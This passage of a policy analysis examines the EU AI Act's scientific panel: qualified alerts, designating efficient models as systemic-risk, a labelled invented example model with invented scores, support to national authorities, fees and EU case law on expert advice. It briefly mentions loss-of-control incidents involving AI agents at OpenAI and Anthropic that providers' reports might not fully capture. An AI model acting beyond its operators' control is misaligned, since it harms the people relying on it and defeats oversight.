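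| Serious-incident report | The provider of a systemic-risk model | Information on the incident and possible corrective measures | No deadline in the Act |

The Commission can act without an alert, as the August requests for information show. *The Law of Stop* (2026) observes that the panel can raise concerns but has no independent power to access a model or make anyone act on its findings. An alert may therefore add little beyond a deadline.

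A qualified alert may widen the purposes for which the Commission can use its powers. The Commission's ordinary requests seek documents and information to show that a provider is complying with its duties. After an alert, Article 90 allows the Commission to use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which may be a risk without any suspected breach. An alert could therefore give the Commission a better response to a company that argued it had complied with every rule and did not have to answer further questions, although no court has tested this reading.

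A company that builds products on another firm's model can complain under Article 89, and may notice problems early because it uses the model every day. But it has to claim that the provider broke the Act, and it may hesitate when its business depends on that provider. Panel members should not depend on providers in this way, and they can send an alert without alleging a breach.

Incident reports can be the fastest source, because the provider has the logs. Companies must report incidents to the EU immediately, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Their reports may be incomplete, though, because they may have missed some of what their agents did. A provider may also decide that the law does not require a report on a model under test. Experts who compare several companies' reports might see a pattern that no single report shows, but the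 Implementing Regulation does not give the panel automatic access to the reports.

Employees can also report problems through two tools the Commission has introduced, one for complaints and one for whistleblowers. Both have confidentiality measures, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An engineer at an AI company may know about a hidden problem long before an outside expert could suspect it. Unless the AI Office shares such tips with the panel, the panel will be least able to help with these hidden problems.

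### No known alerts by late November 2026

There is no public record of the panel issuing a qualified alert. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists alerts among the panel's core responsibilities but mentions none being issued. The Commission's 25 November account of the panel's second regular meeting also describes alerting as one of the panel's tasks, but reports only that members had contributed questions about the loss-of-control incidents.

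This is not conclusive, because an alert could be confidential and the AI Office might have closed it without telling anyone. But ECO's report of Virkkunen's conversation with journalists about the November questions mentions no alert either. The panel had also only just begun to settle the scope of its work. It most likely had not issued an alert by then, and may have seen little reason to send one about incidents the AI Office was already asking about.

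## From an alert to designating a model as a systemic risk

After a qualified alert, a model enters the systemic-risk class only if the Commission designates it. The Act is designed for most models to enter the class through their providers' notifications, so designation matters mainly for unreported models and for efficient ones below the compute threshold.

### Routes into the class

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, allows a provider two weeks to notify the Commission. The two weeks run from the day the model has high impact capabilities, or the day it becomes known that it will. According to the Commission's FAQ, providers should estimate training compute before they start a large pre-training run, the first and usually the most expensive stage of training. The AI Office can therefore learn about a large model months before anyone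 outside the company can test it.

A provider that contests the classification can send its arguments with the notification. Citing safeguards generally doesn't help, because a model that needs them still presents the risk they control. The extra duties apply unless and until the Commission accepts the arguments.

| Situation | First step | Provisions | Start of the extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
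| The model has high impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | The provider notifies the Commission | Articles 51(1)(a), 51(2) and 52(1) | When the model meets the condition |
| The provider of such a model has not notified | The Commission learns of the model and may designate it | Article 52(1) | When the model met the condition, even if the designation comes later |
| The model has equivalent capabilities or impact | The Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert | Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) | When the Commission designates it |

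The condition in Article 51(1)(a) concerns capabilities and does not mention compute. On a literal reading, a provider whose small model matched the best in the world would have to notify the Commission. But the Commission says in its published answers that providers of models below 10^25 FLOP need not notify it, or follow the safety and security rules, unless it designates their model. This gives small developers a clear answer, but it means the AI Office will learn of an unusually efficient model only through its own monitoring or from outsiders such as the panel.

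### The criteria in Annex XIII

When the Commission considers designating a model as equivalent to the most advanced ones, it must take seven criteria into account. In plain words, and in the order of Prighter's *Annex XIII*, they are:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model;
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens (words or pieces of words);
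- training compute, or signs of it such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use;
- reach, where the Act presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model;
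- the number of registered end users.

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a passing score. A recital reproduced in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of these articles, calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for models that run agents. The first three criteria mostly measure the resources used to build a model, so an efficient model will tend to rank low on them, and an alert about it has to rely on the later criteria.

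The 10,000-user presumption is the only clear-cut test in the annex, and it is easier to apply to some models than others. A company that sells access to a model knows its business customers, but if it offers the weights for download without registration, thousands of firms may use the model without any of them counting as a registered user.

Popularity alone does not seem enough to put a model in the class. The phrase "capabilities or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) suggests that it could be, but *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also present systemic risk as the Act defines it elsewhere, and that definition concerns risks specific to high-impact capabilities. On this reading, a mediocre model that helps 10,000 firms write invoices should stay outside the class, because the presumption establishes only a large impact on the market and the Commission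 still has to show a risk that comes from what the model can do.

### The wrong letter in Article 52(4)

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* shows that an alert can be based on concrete risk, under point (a) of Article 90(1), or on the Article 51 conditions, under point (b). Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model following an alert "pursuant to Article 90(1), point (a)", although one would expect designation to follow from point (b).

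Under a literal reading of the Act, an alert about a concrete danger could trigger a designation, but an alert that a model is as capable as the leading ones could not. Yet an alert about a danger might contain little of what the Commission needs to designate a model, since most of Annex XIII concerns a model's size, abilities and users.

One possible defence of the literal text doesn't fit the rest of the Act. On this reading, point (b) might be meant for models that already have high impact capabilities but whose providers never notified, since the Commission can designate those under Article 52(1). Point (a) would then cover dangerous models without such capabilities. But Article 51(1)(b) mentions designation after an alert without limiting the ground, and the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces describes alerts as a way to flag models that possibly belong in the systemic-risk class.

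The drafting history also suggests a mistake. In Algolia's *Title-Viiia-General-Purpose-Ai-Models*, a copy of the provisional agreement on the Act, the classification article describes an alert "that a general purpose AI model has capabilities or impact equivalent" to those in its first condition, which is plainly an alert about classification. The procedural article in the same draft, in Algolia's *Article 52b*, already refers to point (a). The legislators most likely chose the wrong letter before the final text and never noticed, and the amendments of July 2026 didn't correct it.

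Even point (b) is slightly circular. One of the conditions in Article 51 is a decision by the Commission, so an alert that a model meets this condition could be true only after the designation that the alert was supposed to prompt. The sensible reading is that the panel has to suspect equivalent capabilities or impact and leave the decision to the Commission.

None of this should stop a designation, because the Commission can always act on its own initiative, including after reading an alert. In its decision, a careful Commission would cite that power as well as the alert. An alert that cites both grounds would also remove an argument the provider could make in court, though probably a weak one.

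### A model trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The following company, model and test scores are invented. In October 2026 the company releases a language model, M, whose training compute comes to 40% of the threshold:

- 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, from the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token (6 × 40 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens);
- 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes;
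- 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP for generating private training text with a larger model (2 × 200 billion parameters × 400 billion tokens).

The last item is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Under the Commission's counting rules, the provider must count the compute that produced the text, unless the text is publicly accessible. It does not have to count the compute that trained the larger model. If that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, including it would raise M's total from 4 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^25, well over the threshold.

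Estimates of this kind can be inaccurate. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, gives an estimate for the larger one that is about 2.2 times what a standard assumption about chip use would produce. If the estimate for M were too low by the same factor, the true figure would be 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, still just below the threshold.

M also performs better when it uses more compute to answer. In its strongest setting, it makes 64 attempts at a problem and picks the answer it rates highest. The panel's members test M on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how well a model works out the rules of unfamiliar games, and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. They compare M with A and B, two models trained above the threshold, and with the best model available.

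| Invented scores | M, one attempt | M, 64 attempts | Model A | Model B | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 11% | 29% | 27% | 33% | 60% |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 36% | 62% | 58% | 66% | 96% |

#### What the alert would have to show

The members would need to run every model under the same conditions, with the same tools and a stated compute budget, and report how uncertain the scores are. If the mathematics test has 50 problems, a score of 62% has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. M's true success rate could plausibly lie between about 49% and 75%. That range includes the scores of A and B but not that of the best model, so the members could say that M is in the same group as A and B, but not that it is exactly as good. Two benchmarks would hardly be enough to support this claim, and a longer series of tests would make it much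 stronger.

High scores in games and mathematics are also weak evidence of danger. The alert should include results from a test of something that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into a realistic computer network. This would answer the argument that the law requires systemic risk as well as capability. Evidence of reach would help too. If the company advertises that 12,000 European businesses have registered to use M, the panel could quote the claim, and the Commission could later ask for the exact number.

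Designation does not depend on the estimate of training compute, and the members could send the alert even if the provider had published nothing about M's size. The estimate does explain why the provider did not notify.

#### How the provider could answer

The company's best argument is that the members compared M with the wrong models. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models, the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. M scores half as high as the best model on one test and two-thirds as high on the other. The company could argue that A and B are in the class because they exceeded a compute threshold, and that equalling them does not make M one of the most advanced models.

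The Commission could reply that the legislators treated 10^25 FLOP as a sign of high impact capabilities, so it would be odd to regulate A and B but leave out a model that equals them. It could also point to M's 12,000 business users, because an equivalent impact is enough under Article 51(1)(b). These arguments are reasonable, but the Act's wording favours the company. The alert would be much easier to defend if M came close to the leading models.

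A second, less persuasive objection is that the 64 attempts belong to the service built around M and that the model itself deserves the lower scores. The annex includes scalability and access to tools, and anyone who wants to misuse a model will use its strongest setting. Doing so would also take little compute. If each attempt produced 20,000 tokens, 64 attempts would take about 10^17 FLOP, or roughly two and a half minutes on one of the chips used for Thomson, running at 30% of its peak speed.

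The company could also argue that M learned the style of such tests from the larger model and does worse on real work. This might well be true of a distilled model, and the members should have checked it before sending the alert. Article 52 sets out no procedure for the provider to reply before a designation, but it would be strange, and legally risky, for the Commission to decide without hearing from it.

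#### What designation would change

Suppose the Commission designates M on 1 April 2027. Under Article 55, the company then has the same duties on risk, incidents and security as every other provider of a model with systemic risk. The security duty covers cyberattacks and theft, and applies to both M and the hardware it runs on. The company must also evaluate M with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm.

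The company could show compliance by following the safety and security chapter of the code of practice, or by persuading the Commission that its own methods are adequate. If it had released M under a free licence, it would also lose the open-source exemptions. It would then have to document M for authorities and for firms that build on it and, if it was based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Article 52 provides no grace period, which is hard on a company that had no reason to prepare, so in practice the Commission might have to give it a reasonable time to comply.

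Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 do not have to comply until 2 August 2027, and the Commission treats all versions from the same provider and pre-training run as one model. If M were an improved version of a model released in July 2025, designating it in April 2027 would create no enforceable duties for four months.

The company could ask for a reassessment from 1 October 2027, six months after the decision. It would need objective and detailed reasons that had arisen since the April decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it reassessed the model and decided on 15 January 2028 to keep the designation, the company would have to wait until 15 July to ask again.

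The strongest new reason would probably be that other models had improved. By October 2027 the best models might be so far ahead of M that it no longer resembled them. But M would be just as useful to a criminal as before, unless people had found better defences in the meantime. The Commission says that the class may change with society's adaptation as well as with the state of the art, so it could refuse to lift a model's designation if the only reason was that better models had appeared.

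### What a fixed threshold misses

Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every *h* years. A capability that once needed 10^25 FLOP will need only *C* FLOP after *h* × log₂(10^25 / *C*) years. For M's 4 × 10^24 FLOP, that is about 1.3*h* years. If the halving time were one year, a company could build a model like M about sixteen months after the first equally capable model crossed the 10^25 threshold. For a model trained with a tenth of the threshold's compute, the gap would be a little over three years.

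Compute used when answering, which the threshold doesn't include, could shorten these periods. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may require only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons at length. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and a hundredfold reduction is unlikely for every task. But even a 2.5-fold reduction would cover the gap between M and the threshold.

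The European Commission knew about this problem before enforcement began. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A legal analysis, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025), had warned that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold, and that the code of practice could matter little if the Commission classified models wrongly.

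Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts on how to classify models, and later published six studies by them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, partly because of synthetic data and reasoning at the time of use. They still thought compute was the best measure available before a model's release, and said their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. Other studies in the series cover high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, 2025). The panel can build on this work, and one of its members, José Hernández-Orallo, was the first-named author of the internal report that preceded the studies.

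Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. As companies spend more on training, the threshold would have to rise to keep the class that small. Greater efficiency, however, is a reason to lower it. The Commission can't do both with a single number, because a high threshold misses models like M and a low one burdens dozens of developers whose models are far from the most advanced. This is the best argument for designation by expert judgement, which would let the Commission keep a high threshold for the large training runs and pick out the few efficient models that matter.

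Companies can also stay below the threshold by choosing how they build a model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding a smaller model and using more compute when the model is run. The method can make a large difference under the EU's rule for modified models. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 10^25, and a modification that uses 4 × 10^24 falls below it. If the company cannot know or estimate the original's compute, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the same modification exceeds.

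Companies report their own compute figures. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check that these figures were accurate or that companies had disclosed all their training runs. Capability tests avoid part of this problem, because outsiders can test a released model regardless of how it was trained.

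### Certainty, benchmarks and the courts

The threshold's great advantage is that a developer can calculate whether its model exceeds it. The larger Thomson model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, or 7.1 × 10^23 assuming the chips ran at full speed throughout. Both figures are far below 10^25, so its developers could conclude that the stricter rules did not apply. But a company cannot calculate whether the Commission will find its model equivalent to the leading ones under seven unweighted criteria.

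A company in M's position might respond by publishing fewer test results or by offering the strongest setting only to large customers. Either would be bad for safety research. Companies are less likely to respond this way if they know beforehand which tests count and how close to the leaders a model must be to be designated.

Benchmarks are a weak basis for so many legal obligations. Test questions leak into training data, scores depend on how much compute the tester allows, and a test stops being informative once every good model gets nearly full marks. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects evaluations as the main threshold because they cannot cover every risk an advanced system may pose, and favors a compute limit that a panel of experts revises regularly. That is a good argument against replacing the EU's compute threshold with tests, but a weaker one against using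 tests for designation, where they only have to identify the occasional model that the threshold has missed and a person has to explain the result.

A designated company could ask the EU courts to annul the decision. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so an early case could settle questions such as whether "most advanced" means the single best model or a larger group. The Commission might lose, or it might avoid designating models for fear of losing. Courts usually give EU institutions some latitude on complex technical questions but expect careful reasoning. An alert backed by reproducible tests and 31 votes would help the Commission provide that reasoning.

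On balance, the route is worth having, provided the Commission uses it rarely and for clear cases. It would be wise for the Commission to set out its method before the first case. Article 52(4) lets it specify and update the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. It could use one to name the kinds of test that count and to define the group of models for comparison. M would then be an easier case to decide, whether or not the Commission designated it.

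The first case may look very different from M. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* points out that the Commission could designate the protein-design model ESM3, partly because of its specific inputs and outputs, even though it took only about 10^24 FLOP to train. The obstacle is still the guidelines, under which a model normally has to generate language, images or video to count as general-purpose.

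### No known designation and no public list

As of late November 2026, there is no public record of the Commission designating any model, either after an alert or on its own initiative. The Brussels Times' 31 July article on the start of enforcement covers the panel, the complaints tool and the new powers but mentions no designation. In October, Euronews described the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules, but the dispute over those incidents was not about which models count as models with systemic risk.

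The lack of designations is not very surprising, because the Commission does not need to designate the largest developers' models if their providers notify it, and the panel had had members for less than six months.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, but it sets no deadline. The Commission does not appear to have published the list, although providers' duty to notify has applied since August 2025. Confidentiality could justify leaving out a model that a company has not yet announced, but it would hardly justify leaving out one that anybody can use.

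Without a list of classified models, a firm that builds on a model cannot easily check whether the model's provider has the extra duties. A provider's signature on the code's safety and security chapter is only a rough clue, because it doesn't show which of the provider's models are classified. Panel members also need to know which models are classified if they want to show that an efficient model matches several of them. Unless the AI Office tells them, they have to guess from estimates of training compute.

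## Helping national authorities

The panel can also help national market surveillance authorities with the finished products they check. Authorities can reach its members only through the AI Office.

### Four kinds of help

| Kind of help | Who asks for it | What members do | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for one authority, Article 68(3)(b) | A market surveillance authority | Advise on its investigation | Article 14 of the Implementing Regulation |
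| Cross-border surveillance, Article 68(3)(c) | Probably the authorities involved, or the AI Office | Advise on a system that concerns several countries | None of its own |
| Union safeguard procedure, Articles 68(3)(d) and 81 | The AI Office | Help it assess one country's measure against a system after another country objects | The usual one for AI Office requests |
| Access to the pool of experts, Article 69 | A member state | Support its enforcement of the Act | Article 14, if a market surveillance authority asks |

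Support for one authority and access to the pool of experts overlap almost completely. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation lists them as separate tasks for the panel's Secretariat, but it sets out a procedure only for market surveillance authorities. A ministry relying on Article 69 would therefore have no set procedure to follow, and should probably send its request through the market surveillance authority.

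*Recital 151* describes the members as a "pool of experts" from which states can request support. This suggests that states get help from individual members, and that advice from three of them would not represent the opinion of all sixty.

The safeguard procedure could create a conflict of interest if panel members are asked to advise on a ban they helped bring about. For example, three members might help one country's authority investigate a system. If the authority then bans the system and another country objects, the AI Office may want the panel's advice on whether the ban was justified. The regulation does not mention this situation, but the Commission could avoid the conflict by appointing three of the other 57 members to give that advice.

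### How an authority makes a request

Article 14 of the Implementing Regulation requires the AI Office to give authorities a practical way to apply for help. An authority must state the purpose of the help and show that the help is necessary and proportionate. The request must concern market surveillance under the AI Act, so an authority could not use it to get advice on an ordinary data protection case.

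The AI Office then assesses the request, and must consider the panel's capacity and whether all member states can get effective access to experts. If it approves the request, the Commission must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors. For most other panel tasks, the Commission can choose whether to appoint such a team. If the AI Office refuses the request, it must give the authority its reasons.

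It has two weeks to process a complete request, but as with alerts, its questions can delay the start of that period. The regulation sets no deadline for the experts' answer and provides no appeal against a refusal.

Article 14 does not define "necessary", but it omits the strict test that applies when a rapporteur wants a company's documents. An authority should therefore need to show only that it lacks the relevant expertise and can't reasonably find it elsewhere.

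Making every authority go through the AI Office stops 27 governments from competing for the same few specialists and lets the Office notice when two authorities are asking the same question. But the Office is also likely to be the panel's heaviest user. It must consider the panel's capacity before approving a national request, but no rule requires it to do so before giving the panel work of its own. Reserving some of the members' working days each year for national requests would be a simple remedy.

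Member states will also find it hard to see how the AI Office divides the panel's time. The Office has to report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for company documents, but not on national authorities' requests for the panel's help. A small country whose request was refused would have to ask other member states whether theirs had been accepted.

Publishing an opinion during an investigation could reveal an authority's suspicions to the company, and none of the exceptions to the Secretariat's duty to publish opinions covers an authority's wish to keep them secret. The Secretariat could reasonably argue that waiting until the investigation ends is not an "undue" delay.

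### Who pays

The original Article 69, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 69 AI Act*, allowed fees for the experts' help. It required the Commission to set the structure and level of these fees in the Implementing Regulation, but the Commission did not do so.

The legislators solved this by dropping the requirement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Member states "may be required to pay fees" at a rate equivalent to what the Commission pays panel members under the Implementing Regulation. According to the preamble, the change simplifies the fee structure.

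The amendment makes the structure shorter, but an authority still cannot look up the price, because the Implementing Regulation gives no rates of pay. The amended article also does not specify who decides whether to charge a fee. The preamble mentions fees that states pay "to the experts", so the money is presumably for the members. If nobody charges a fee, members may work unpaid, because the Commission must pay them only for the AI Office's own requests.

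The old text also required the Commission to consider access for all member states when it set the fees, which could have justified a discount for small countries. Under the new text, Malta and Germany would pay the same rate, and the only obvious way to help Malta would be not to charge it at all.

The fees are probably modest. If three members each worked ten days at a hypothetical rate of €500 a day, the authority would pay €15,000, far less than the cost of employing a specialist for a year. The amended Article 69 also requires the Commission to facilitate timely access to the experts and to coordinate their help with the EU's AI testing support, a separate scheme under Article 84. An authority that needs many tests may be better off using the testing scheme.

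### What the Omnibus moved to the AI Office

The Omnibus also changed which cases national authorities handle. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or, since the Omnibus, the same corporate group. These powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

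National authorities still supervise some systems even when the same company made both the model and the system. These include AI in products with their own EU safety rules, in critical infrastructure and in the courts, as well as systems provided by police forces, border agencies or financial institutions. National authorities also supervise most organisations that use somebody else's system. If an employer buys a hiring tool from the developer of the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the developer and the national authority supervises the employer.

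An authority that suspects a breach in a system the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to look into it. The Office must reply within four months, either saying that it intends to act or explaining why it will not. This is a request for enforcement, so it does not entitle the authority to a team from the panel. The Office can bring in outside experts for such cases, including staff of national authorities if those authorities agree.

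These changes should reduce national requests about the leading developers' own chatbots. But they may leave the panel less time for the remaining requests, because the AI Office has more cases on which it might want advice. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which led to the Omnibus, the European Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 full-time posts for its new tasks. It expected to fill 15 of them by moving existing staff.

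### A recruitment tool in a small country

In an invented example, a firm in a small member state starts selling a tool that ranks job applicants in January 2028. The tool runs on a general-purpose model made by an unrelated foreign company, so the national authority is responsible for the tool. The Act's main duties for recruitment tools apply from 2 December 2027, so they cover this one. Tools already on the market by that date are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

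In March the authority hears that the tool ranks women lower than men. It gives the tool 200 CVs from each group, with equivalent qualifications, and the tool shortlists 30% of the men and 27% of the women. The authority's staff do not know how to interpret this difference, so they ask the panel for help.

#### What the panel could answer

The members could quickly tell the authority that its test was too small. The standard error of the gap is √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.27 × 0.73) / 200), or about 4.5 percentage points, so a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. The authority would need about 3,500 CVs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. Submitting each CV twice, with only the name changed, would probably require fewer CVs.

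If the larger test confirmed the gap, the members could look for its cause by giving the same CVs to the underlying model with neutral instructions instead of the firm's. If the gap disappeared, the firm's instructions would be the likely cause, and the firm could change them. If it remained, other tools built on the same model might have the same fault, and authorities elsewhere would want to know. The members could also advise on whether a proposed fix worked or only hid the problem from this test.

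Few members may have experience with questions about hiring, but their skills are suited to determining whether a fault lies in the model or in the product built around it.

#### What it could not decide

The members have no power to decide whether the firm has broken the AI Act, to order it to change the tool or to fine it. The national authority makes those decisions and can ignore the members' advice. The courts and the country's equality body handle any claim that the tool unlawfully discriminated against someone. Under the European Union's amendments, an equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for documents it needs for its work.

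Information about the model would be harder to get. The firm should have a written agreement with the model's provider that sets out the information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the Act, and the authority could start with that agreement. If that was not enough, the rapporteur could try to get the Commission to request documents from the provider, but the team could then share only its conclusions with the authority. The authority would often do better to use Article 75(3) of the Act, which lets it ask the AI Office for information about a model when it cannot otherwise finish its investigation.

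Timing could be a problem too. If the authority applied in mid-March and the AI Office asked one question, the team might start work at the end of April. The panel's first term ends a month later, and the regulation contains no rule on unfinished tasks. The Commission would have to renew the three members' appointments or find replacements.

### Ten requests at once

If ten authorities had requests approved at the same time, the Commission would need 30 members, half the panel, assuming nobody served on two teams. Twenty requests would require all 60. If every EU country asked at once, there would be 81 places to fill, and many members would have to serve on two teams. The regulation allows this, but most members have other jobs.

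The panel would run out of the right specialists much sooner. Suppose all ten requests concerned hiring tools and six members knew the subject well. Those six could fill two teams, and the other eight teams would have no specialists in the subject.

The AI Office has to consider capacity and fair access, but the regulation sets no order of priority. Taking requests in order of arrival would favour countries whose authorities have enough staff to apply quickly. It would be better to start with authorities that have the least expertise and with questions whose answers others can reuse. The regulation also provides no waiting list. The AI Office can refuse a request only by finding that it is not necessary and proportionate, so if the panel were too busy to take on a justified request, the Office would have to describe that request as disproportionate.

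If the ten authorities were investigating the same tool, one team could design a test for all of them, which would take three members instead of 30. Cross-border support seems meant for this kind of work. Article 14 neither mentions nor rules out joint requests. When the European Commission announced the panel, it listed cross-border market surveillance among the areas members would focus on.

### No known requests by late November 2026

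There is no public record of a national authority asking for the panel's help. The European Commission's account of the Board meeting on 18 November, where the panel's chair spoke, mentions no such request. Since the AI Office does not have to tell the Board about requests, outsiders might not hear of one until the Secretariat publishes an opinion.

Many countries were slow to set up the authorities that would make the requests. Member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025, as Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* noted when the Commission adopted the Implementing Regulation. In November 2025, the Commission listed delays in designating authorities among the problems that could jeopardise the Act. The legislators also cited the delays as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. At the Board meeting in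 November 2026, member states were still presenting their work on appointing market surveillance authorities. The Commission did not publish how many had finished.

With those rules postponed, authorities had less to investigate. The first requests may well concern a new ban, applying from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can also cover a system not intended for this purpose if such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The European Union considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. An authority with no AI specialists would struggle to judge that, but panel members could test it fairly easily.

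An authority without specialists might also struggle to write the request, because it has to explain what it needs to know and why the help is proportionate. An authority that employs specialists will find this easier, but it needs the panel less. The AI Office could help by publishing a short form with worked examples, and by using its questions about an incomplete request to help the authority finish it.

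## What the EU's food, medicines and chemicals committees show

The EU already relies on outside scientists for decisions about food, medicines and chemicals. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises on risks in food, including genetically modified crops. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has a committee for human medicines, whose opinions the Commission uses when it decides whether to approve a drug. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has a committee for risk assessment. Like the AI panel, these bodies advise and leave the final decision to others.

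No court is known to have ruled on an alert or a designation under the AI Act. Case law on the older committees is the best guide to how judges might treat one. The most useful cases concern medicines and an animal feed committee that advised the Commission in the 1990s.

### When officials reject the experts' conclusion

For about 30 years, European farmers gave pigs and poultry the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Pfizer was the world's only producer, according to *Precautionary Principle*, a note in the German Law Journal. Many people feared that heavy use of antibiotics on farms would breed resistant bacteria and make human medicines less effective.

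Denmark took emergency action against virginiamycin in January 1998. The Commission then consulted its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN), which concluded in July that the antibiotic posed no immediate danger to public health in Denmark. SCAN's reason was that Denmark had produced no new data showing that resistance passed from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut. According to the passages Pfizer later quoted in court, there were signs of resistance genes in people in the Netherlands, but nobody knew how common they were, and there were no data on the Danish population.

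In December 1998 the Council withdrew virginiamycin's authorisation across the EU anyway. It relied on parts of SCAN's analysis, a Danish study that arrived after the opinion, and reports by other scientific bodies. It did not wait for a working group on antibiotic resistance that was due to report in mid-1999.

Pfizer sued and lost. Times Higher Education's *Pfizer Animal Health SA v Council of the European Union* (2002), a reprint of the official press release, records that the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, dismissed the action on 11 September 2002. The judges explained how officials and experts should divide the work in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Pfizer Animal Health vs Consejo de la Union Europea* (2002):

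1. The institution asks the experts the factual questions that it needs answered.
2. The experts reply with a reasoned analysis based on current knowledge.
3. The institution checks whether the experts' reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant.
4. If it rejects their conclusion, it must explain why, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. It can use a second opinion from the same committee, other evidence of at least equal weight, or the parts of the opinion that it accepts.

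The judges did not want the experts' conclusion to bind the institutions. The Commission answers to the European Parliament, whereas SCAN's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. The judges thought scientific legitimacy alone did not justify exercising public power. But they rejected the Council's claim at the hearing that nothing in SCAN's opinion could influence its position.

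Paskalev (2012), in *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, argues that the court reviewed whether the institutions' conclusions followed from the evidence, without judging the science itself. The judges did not have to decide whether virginiamycin was dangerous. Officially, they looked only for a manifest error, a misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion. But Paskalev thinks they were much more rigorous than the Court of Justice had been in the earlier FEDESA case, where it treated the Council as free to choose because the evidence was disputed.

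### What this would mean for the AI panel

Pfizer's case would matter most if the panel advised against designating a model and the Commission designated it anyway. The model's provider would quote the panel's opinion in court, and the Commission would need an answer of similar scientific quality. A second set of tests might be enough, as might a part of the panel's own analysis that supported designation.

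A failed vote on an alert is more ambiguous. If 29 members vote for an alert, two short of a majority, that does not mean the panel has found the model safe, because some members may have abstained. The company would still try to use the result, so the Commission would be wise to answer members' objections before designating the model.

The ruling helps much less when the panel warns of a danger and the AI Office closes the alert. Requiring the Office to explain itself would fit the judges' reasoning, but it is hard to see who would sue. Pfizer could sue because the Council had taken away its market. When an alert is closed, the company has no reason to sue, and the panel might not be able to because it is an advisory body. A member of the public would probably struggle to show that the decision affected them differently from everybody else. The case law therefore protects companies from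 unjustified action better than it protects the public when a regulator wrongly fails to act. That makes a written duty to give reasons for closing an alert more important, because judges may never hear a case that lets them create one.

The judgment also supports publishing disagreements. SCAN's rules of procedure required its opinions to include a scientific explanation and all minority views. The judges considered this essential for the authority to decide properly whether to act. The AI panel's regulation has no such requirement. The Commission would be in a stronger position in court over an alert passed by 31 votes to 29 if the text gave the 29 members' reasons and the Commission had answered them.

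### Designating a model without asking the panel

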